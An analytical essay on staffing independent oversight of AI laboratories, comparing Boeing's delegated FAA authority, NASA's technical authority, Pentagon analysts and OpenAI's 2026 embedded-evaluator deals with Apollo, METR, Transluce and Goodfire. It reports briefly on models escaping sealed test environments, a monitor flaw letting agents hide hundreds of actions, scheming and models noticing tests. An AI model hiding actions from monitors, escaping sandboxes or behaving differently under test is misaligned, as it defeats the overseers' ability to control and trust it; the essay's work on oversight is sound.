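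The committee found that people with delegated authority knew things the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed to this.

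Part of the reason was financial, since Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA. Employees did notice problems, which is the advantage claimed for relying on insiders, but what they knew mostly got no further than their managers.

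Besides blaming Boeing's employees, the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so a regulator's staff can be overruled too.

Boeing's directors knew even less than the FAA. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue them because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and heard about safety only when management chose to raise it. The directors settled without admitting fault, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million.

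Congress kept the delegation system and tried to protect the people in it. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each representative and barred Boeing's managers from interfering with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still affect a representative's salary and ranking for layoffs.

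### NASA's technical authority

NASA's engineers faced similar pressure from budgets and launch dates, though the agency had no shareholders. In January 2003, foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck its left wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

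The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Much of the safety staff's funding came from the shuttle programme, so the people they were checking were also their customers. The board recommended a technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every request for an exception. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

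NASA set up an engineering and safety centre in 2003, with its own budget for independent tests. It then made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated decisions about particular systems to named engineers. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced that arrangement with one run through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. The people holding this authority work closely with projects, but the projects do not pay them for exercising it, and they can take a disagreement to the administrator.

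In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that does not prove Griffin was right. But he knew about the objection and took responsibility for the decision, whereas the managers of Columbia's last flight never properly heard their engineers' worries.

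### How these arrangements do on the four tests

| Arrangement | Who hires and dismisses? | Who pays? | Who sets the work? | Who reads the findings first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who answer an expert director | Management | The company | Management, apart from the director's questions | Management |
| Internal auditors | The board for the head of audit, who hires the rest | The company, from a budget the board approves | The board, by approving the audit plan | Often managers, who comment on drafts |
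| Boeing's representatives before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | FAA rules and Boeing managers | Boeing |
| NASA's technical authority | NASA's engineering and safety offices | NASA, outside the project's budget | Agency standards and senior engineers | Often the project, with a right of appeal to the administrator |

Internal audit comes closest to the independence an overseer needs, provided the board uses its powers over the audit budget, the audit plan and the head of audit. People can still criticise the company that pays them. Huawei paid the staff of the British centre that examined its equipment, and they found serious faults in it. But Boeing's managers controlled their engineers' careers as well as their pay, so the engineers had little protection when the overseer's interests and the company's diverged. NASA's example is encouraging about funding, but its administrator could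 both hear an objection and stop a launch, whereas an overseer outside a laboratory's management first has to make sure that objections reach it.

At OpenAI, internal auditors might report to the wrong committee. They would normally report to the audit committee of the company that employs them, in this case the corporation that builds the models. The agreement with California requires the corporation to have an audit committee made up of independent directors, though Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it exists. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the nonprofit. Unless OpenAI gave the auditors a second reporting line, that committee would get their findings only after another board had read them.

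## The case for outside evaluators instead of employees

An overseer can also get technical help from specialist organisations that examine AI models from more than one laboratory. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and by October 2026 it was looking into incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An engineer on the staff of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would know one company well but have little to compare it with.

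People who can do this work are also scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. If every board, trust and agency hired its own five engineers, few of those teams would have both a biologist and a network security specialist, but a shared organisation could have enough work for both.

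Outside evaluators can publish their findings, which a board's employees rarely can, and they leave when the job ends, before they grow close to the people they are checking. They can also turn down work. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Scheming research* records that it declined to give a formal assessment of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6.

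Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models just before release, and they had to hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, said in a published disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model, but it got four. The standard SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside the companies, partly because more time with a finished model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Pre-release tests miss risks that come from internal use or from a company's own procedures. Models have also become better at noticing tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

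### The pledges of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman matched the pledge on 12 September, promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

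Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Since December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic have also had a joint business group that promotes the use of Anthropic's products in large companies. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

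*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, which may not be true of a small nonprofit with one large client. But the people at Accenture who would have to risk that business also profit from it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves.

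On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, does not set out how the reviews should work, so a company could satisfy it with almost any outsider it chose.

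### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different jobs and very different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
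| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results | One run; the two sides have yet to settle the scope of a second study, of OpenAI's monitors |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

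Goodfire fits least well with the others. Mowshowitz thinks its job looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, under human control. OpenAI has given them four claims to check:

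- Training did not give models a reason to attempt subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate efforts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

This is a sensible way to set up an audit, because each claim could turn out to be false. To check the claims, Apollo will get relevant code and training data, along with records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards where available. It will also be able to question versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold material when providing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because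 it is unfavourable. Apollo will often have to take OpenAI's word for why it withheld something.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer therefore couldn't discuss a private worry with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI finding out.

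Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot demand a cut just because a finding is embarrassing. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records, if its agreed access includes them, and publish what it finds. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule protects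 OpenAI from careless remarks that turn out to be wrong. But it could also keep Apollo from publishing information that is hard to prove from outside, such as the warnings about monitoring that two employees reportedly gave executives before the Hugging Face attack.

### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Few critics wanted OpenAI to cancel the programme. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

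Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could have seen what employees were telling each other. METR had proposed a broad search for misbehaviour, and a footnote in OpenAI's announcement concedes that the agreed scope is narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers as well. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

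Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most to current safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

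OpenAI is right that this goes well beyond a few days with a finished model, but it has not shown that the access is what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, disagrees that it is. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the first terms were a starting point.

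### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

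Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over a report's full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

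OpenAI had allowed less than that over the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

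A description of how to get past a monitor is useful to an attacker, at least until the company fixes the fault. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish, which is ordinary practice in computer security. But a company with the right to remove details that would help a rival or an attacker can easily remove what readers need to judge the risk, because these are often the same details.

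Evaluators also hold back without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The visits grew to six days, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. The researchers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They said these changes, and the redactions, removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they admitted that some decisions about the text reflected a fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. A permanent staff would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

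Evaluators could also lose one of their main advantages, the ability to work at several laboratories at once, because the companies fear leaks. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would prevent people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A large organisation could send different people to each laboratory, but a small one might have to choose between them.

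### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Outside evaluators depend on insiders to explain what the records mean. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had improperly shared information in connection with outside work on safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny this in an open letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they never exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed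 sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this within minutes. On this account, her case had nothing to do with evaluators. The three also deny leaking information about new model designs to the press.

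Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and the letter is the employees' own defence. Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job will probably be more careful with the next evaluator, and may decline to answer a question she would have answered in August.

After the November announcement, all three said that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given what Altman had already promised, and he says nobody had a good answer.

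### Who the evaluators work for

Outside evaluators can refuse payment from AI companies and still have other ties to them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and a place to work. METR does not accept payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close friends or partners at the companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess.

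Koivula and Tlaie propose that the companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies in 2025. Assessors would also rotate after a set period. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence for paying auditors from a central pool. The companies would still control access to their laboratories, though, and could use that to put pressure on assessors.

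The three organizations report to different audiences. Goodfire mostly reports to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will report to the public, after OpenAI has asked for its redactions. Transluce will also report to the public after that step, but it gives the SSC its complete findings, including those on internal-only models that it may not publish. If OpenAI's managers do not resolve a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. Of the published terms, Transluce's are the most useful to an overseer. If they had applied to the unreleased model behind the July attack, the committee would have read Transluce's findings about it, though the public would not have.

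No regulator chose these assessors or can direct them. NPR notes that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that evaluators will stay weak until the law requires their work and specifies how extensive it must be, because the companies now have all the bargaining power.

American state legislators have tried several approaches. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to have outside auditors check them. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers who obtained it would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

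A legal duty to have an audit would do the most to change the bargaining Kokotajlo describes, because a company that refused every auditor's terms would break the law. Under SB 813's approach, if developers can choose between certifiers, a certifier can win business by being lenient, and the developer still gets its legal protection. A register would help an overseer find auditors with a clean record, but few people outside a laboratory would know enough to report a bad auditor. All three measures would work better if the auditor answered to someone other than the company it audits.

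### What a board would still need staff for

OpenAI's assessors do well on the first test of independence because the company cannot fire an Apollo or METR researcher. But it can refuse to admit particular people, and it decides which organisations to invite back. The nonprofits do better than Faculty on pay. They do worse on who sets their work, because each has to agree its scope with OpenAI, although METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. On the last test, OpenAI gets Transluce's report before the public does and can ask for redactions.

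A board could improve most of these results by hiring the evaluators itself. The SSC could choose the evaluator, write the scope, and receive the report on the same day as management. The nonprofit could use its right to the corporation's resources to pay for the work. But somebody would have to know which organisation was good at which kind of test, and draft a scope that OpenAI's managers could not quietly narrow. An expert working for the committee might have noticed that none of the four agreements covers OpenAI's compliance with its own commitments, and commissioned a fifth that did.

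Reports also take work to use. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A director who reads only the conclusions would not know which ones rest on that kind of analysis. Two or three staff could go through the evidence and question a report's authors before they moved on to another job.

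Someone needs to check fixes after the evaluators have gone. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their report. A board employee with access to the system could rerun the attacks from the report, and repeat them each time the company changed its monitors.

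## Does such a staff change decisions? Civilian analysts at the Pentagon

Staff who find a flaw in a test still have to persuade somebody to act on it. The Pentagon has the longest record of civilian experts trying to do this. Its leaders have employed their own analysts since 1961 to check what the armed services ask for, and in 1983 Congress added an office to check the services' weapons tests. These staffs changed some expensive decisions, but leaders ignored them on others. In 2025 a Secretary of Defense got rid of most of the testing office.

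### Where McNamara's options came from

Robert McNamara left the presidency of Ford to become Secretary of Defense in January 1961. He already had plenty of authority, which *Civilian Control*, a history of his reforms, traces to a 1958 law meant to concentrate control of strategy and operations in the president and his civilian advisers. But the Army, Navy and Air Force supplied both his options and the analysis behind them. Each service studied its own needs and sent him its conclusions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers, then tried to agree on one plan for him to accept or reject.

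Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief analyst, had been an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled that the Chiefs used to recommend forces without giving their cost, while budget officials recommended budgets without saying what forces the money would buy. The Chiefs did not become much thriftier. In 1968 they agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, although the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before and received less.

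In a later interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven said every profession prefers the tools it trained on. He did not think the officers were stupid or dishonest. Air Force leaders had spent their careers developing bombers that flew higher, faster and farther, so they wanted the B-70, which did all three. The officers who bargained over the budget commanded bombers and aircraft carriers, and nobody among them argued for the new Polaris missile submarine. RAND's analysts preferred the submarine because a surprise attack could not destroy it, whereas bombers sat on a few vulnerable bases. Kennedy and McNamara sped up Polaris, and the B-70 never went into service.

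### A rival analysis

McNamara made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, his comptroller, or chief budget official. Hitch telephoned Enthoven almost at once. The small group that Enthoven ran under Hitch grew into the Office of Systems Analysis, which became a separate office in 1965 with Enthoven as an assistant secretary. He had gone to Washington because he was frustrated that RAND's studies of important problems kept ending up in files.

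Systems analysis meant stating a force's purpose, listing different ways to achieve it, and comparing their costs and results. To decide how many B-52 bombers to buy, the analysts would also count the airfields, pilots and warning systems, and consider the missiles that might do the same work.

Hitch's Planning, Programming and Budgeting System made these comparisons part of the annual budget. The Pentagon had divided its budget by type of spending, such as personnel or procurement. Hitch also divided it by mission, so that McNamara could see all the country's spending on nuclear retaliation together, across the services.

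The analysts' main instrument was the draft presidential memorandum, a paper addressed to the president that proposed forces for one mission and gave the reasons. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon* (2020) dates the first to 23 September 1961, on long-range nuclear forces. *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting Memoranda, 1968* lists sixteen subjects and outlines the yearly procedure:

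1. The analysts consulted the services and the Joint Chiefs, held a seminar, and prepared a draft for the Secretary.
2. He sent the draft to the services, the Chiefs and his other civilian offices for comment.
3. Staff marked the comments on the draft and summarised them, and he made his decisions.
4. The services and the Chiefs received a tentative record of those decisions and listed the issues they still disputed.
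5. He settled the budget and issued a final record, which fed into his annual statement to Congress.

If the services disliked a draft, they now had to explain what was wrong with it, preferably with figures, or risk seeing it become the decision. In April 1966 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had his staff collect McNamara's arguments about nuclear war, from the memoranda and his testimony, in *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966). According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*, McNamara told President Johnson that he and the Chiefs still disagreed on only five major issues, among them missile defence and a new bomber. They may have settled the rest by argument, or the Chiefs may have contested only the issues they thought they could win.

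The procedure depended on access to the services' own work. In 1961 McNamara considered requiring the services to give him every study they did. Enthoven advised against it because he expected officers to pressure the people writing the studies until the studies were useless. McNamara required it anyway, and told Enthoven and the rest of his staff that it was their job to keep the studies honest. Enthoven later said he was glad to have lost that argument.

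### The warhead table

In the office's best-known work, the analysts asked how many nuclear warheads the United States needed to deter a Soviet attack. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, a colleague from the office, published their estimates of what American retaliation would do to the Soviet Union. The table counts only one-megaton warheads that reach their targets after the Soviet Union has struck first, and assumes a Soviet population of 247 million.

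| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

Increasing the number of warheads from 100 to 200 would kill another 15 million people and destroy another 13% of Soviet industry. An increase from 800 to 1,600 would add eight times as many warheads, but it would kill another 20 million people and destroy no more industry, because the first warheads would hit the largest cities and later ones would hit smaller and smaller towns. Enthoven called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument, because a graph of destruction against spending levels off.

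McNamara decided that the United States needed to be able to destroy 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The table shows that between 200 and 400 delivered warheads would do this. The force had to be larger, since some weapons would not survive a Soviet first strike and others would fail or miss. If only one warhead in four got through, for example, delivering 400 would take 1,600.

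McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman land-based missiles and 41 missile submarines, mainly because more would not have been worth the cost, according to Enthoven and Smith. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that he put the same figures in his public statements to Congress. Anyone who wanted a bigger force therefore had to explain what it would add.

The table cannot show where on the curve to stop. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the 20% to 25% was McNamara's judgement, which the president and Congress accepted. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara agreed with White House aides that a much smaller missile force would be just as good, but told Kennedy that 950 missiles was the fewest he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". If that is accurate, the analysis helped McNamara resist larger requests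 but did not determine the number he chose.

Major William Smith (no relation to K. Wayne Smith), who worked for Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, read an early version of the argument and thought McNamara had made it look stronger than it was. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* (1961), he agreed that extra weapons added little against cities, but noted that this was less true against military targets, unless one made optimistic assumptions about how many American weapons would survive. McNamara had also compared his plan with each service's initial request, which everyone knew was inflated, rather than with the more modest plan the Chiefs had agreed. Smith suspected that this comparison was, deliberately or not, a "straw man".

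His criticism is fair, and it would apply to a laboratory's overseers too. Whoever chooses the alternatives strongly influences the answer. If a board's staff compared a proposed release only with releasing the model without safeguards, almost any plan would look good.

### The F-111, the officers and Vietnam

McNamara's worst procurement dispute was over the TFX, later the F-111. In 1961 he ordered the Air Force and Navy to share one fighter-bomber design, hoping to save about $1 billion. A board of senior officers preferred Boeing's proposal, but in 1962 he and his civilian service secretaries chose General Dynamics, whose two versions shared more parts. The Navy's version grew too heavy to operate comfortably from aircraft carriers, and its programme ended in 1968. That spring, the Air Force sent six of its own F-111s to Southeast Asia and lost three within weeks. The shared design had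 failed, although the Air Force's version later became a capable bomber, which the US Air Force flew until the 1990s and Australia until 2010.

Enthoven and Smith replied that systems analysis had little to do with the choice. That is a better defence of the analysts than of McNamara, because Senate investigators found little written analysis behind his view that General Dynamics' cost estimates were more realistic, and he defended that view largely as his own judgement. A leader whose analysts have often been right may become too comfortable overruling experts without the analysts' help.

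Many officers thought the analysts had no business judging military questions. In 1963 Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, complained in the *Saturday Evening Post* about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" intellectuals, whom he considered overconfident and sometimes arrogant. When a general made a similar point to Enthoven, he reportedly replied that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

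He also answered more seriously that analysis was meant to inform judgement, not replace it, and that it was better at identifying bad choices than at finding the best one. He got his analysts cleared to see basic intelligence data so they could study it themselves. McNamara also paid for an extra Minuteman factory, which he expected never to use, in case their forecasts of the Soviet force proved too low.

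These replies are strongest for nuclear war, where nobody had experience. They are weaker for infantry combat or flying from a carrier, where officers knew things that a young economist did not. Engineers at an AI laboratory have a similar advantage over outsiders because they work with a model every day. Enthoven is also not a very self-critical witness. When an American Heritage interviewer asked what he would have done differently, he said he regretted nothing.

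The office had little influence on the war in Vietnam. Enthoven described himself as living several years in the future, and said he had never been close to the handling of crises. He did fly to Hawaii about once a month in 1966 to check whether the United States was making enough bombs, but that was a question of supply. From 1967 his office published a regular analysis of the war. Its analysts found that the communist side started most of the firefights, which meant it could largely control its own losses. That undermined the American plan to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. According to Enthoven, General Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, did not think he needed this kind of analysis.

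Enthoven and Smith argued that the Vietnam War suffered from too little analysis and too little management from Washington. This is a convenient defence, and the Pentagon had plenty of numbers, since it counted bodies, bombs and sorties throughout the war. But the armed services produced most of these figures, and the independent analysts had a regular role in decisions about the budget but not in decisions about strategy.

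Overseers of AI laboratories could easily repeat this. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consulted its staff only about releases, the staff would have no part in decisions about internal tests.

### The cost office and the testing office

Enthoven left in January 1969, as Richard Nixon took office. Enthoven recalled that Nixon had promised to "root out the whiz-kid approach from the Pentagon". Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, let the services draft their own programmes within budget limits. Systems Analysis survived under other names, but it now reviewed those drafts instead of writing them.

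Systems Analysis kept an important job in estimating costs. The services often understated the price of a weapon until Congress was committed to it. Enthoven's analysts produced their own estimates, which were far higher for the B-70 and for missile defence. Since the 1980s, Congress has required the Pentagon to have an independent cost estimate before it approves a major weapon for development or production. A 2009 law put this work under a Senate-confirmed director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose office descends from Systems Analysis.

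The estimate is mandatory, but the Secretary does not have to cancel a weapon because of it. In 2024 the cost office put the price of Sentinel, a new land-based nuclear missile, at about $141 billion, 81% above the estimate from four years earlier. The Pentagon certified that the missile was essential and that there was no cheaper alternative, ordered changes, and continued the program, though after the new estimate it could no longer claim that Sentinel was the cheaper missile.

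Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) describes the scandals behind it, including rifles that jammed in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. The services had been testing weapons they were eager to buy. The director approves plans for realistic combat tests of major weapons and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The law lets the director communicate directly with the Secretary without anyone else's approval. A major weapon cannot normally enter full production until the director has reported on it.

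The new office had an early success in August 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York after tests that the office had monitored. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the weapon. The Secretary can still buy a weapon after a bad report, but Congress will also have read the report.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the order to save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the order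 also removed all but one of the office's senior executives and ended its contractors' support within seven days. Hegseth put the reasoning more bluntly that November in a speech about buying weapons, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

His argument is plausible, since soldiers can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a bad one, and an office that reviews hundreds of programmes will delay some for little benefit. But more than a year later, members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind the cuts and the promised savings.

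The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). These are the main numbers:

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes under the office's oversight | 265 | 173 |

The starting figure of 126 may overstate the loss, because GAO's breakdown by team adds up to only 89 positions in May 2025. Some programmes also left the oversight list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. But the list had included 237 to 266 programmes in each of the previous four years.

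The remaining staff told GAO that they each handled more programmes, some in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. They lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with the company that managed the database had stopped. They also had less space approved for classified work. The office had long relied on its senior executives to deal with generals as near equals, and the services took it less seriously because those executives had left. GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had.

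Congress objected but did not restore the office. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. By the summer of 2026, the office was studying how many people it needed. It then took its annual reports off its public website, including some that had been there for years, and now only people with a Defense Department card can read them there. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official says the reports were removed for fear that foreign adversaries would use AI to compile American weaknesses from them. Critics saw the removal as another attempt to avoid scrutiny. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has posted copies.

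### Whether overseers lack knowledge or will

This history gives some support to the pessimistic view that overseers usually know enough already but lack the will to act. McNamara had much the same legal powers as the Secretary before him, and things changed in 1961 partly because he wanted to use them. Systems Analysis lost influence when Laird wanted less from it, and the testing office lost most of its staff even though its legal duties had not changed. Enthoven said that independent evaluation only works under a Secretary "who wants it and believes in it". He added that no powerful group has a strong interest in spending defence money well.

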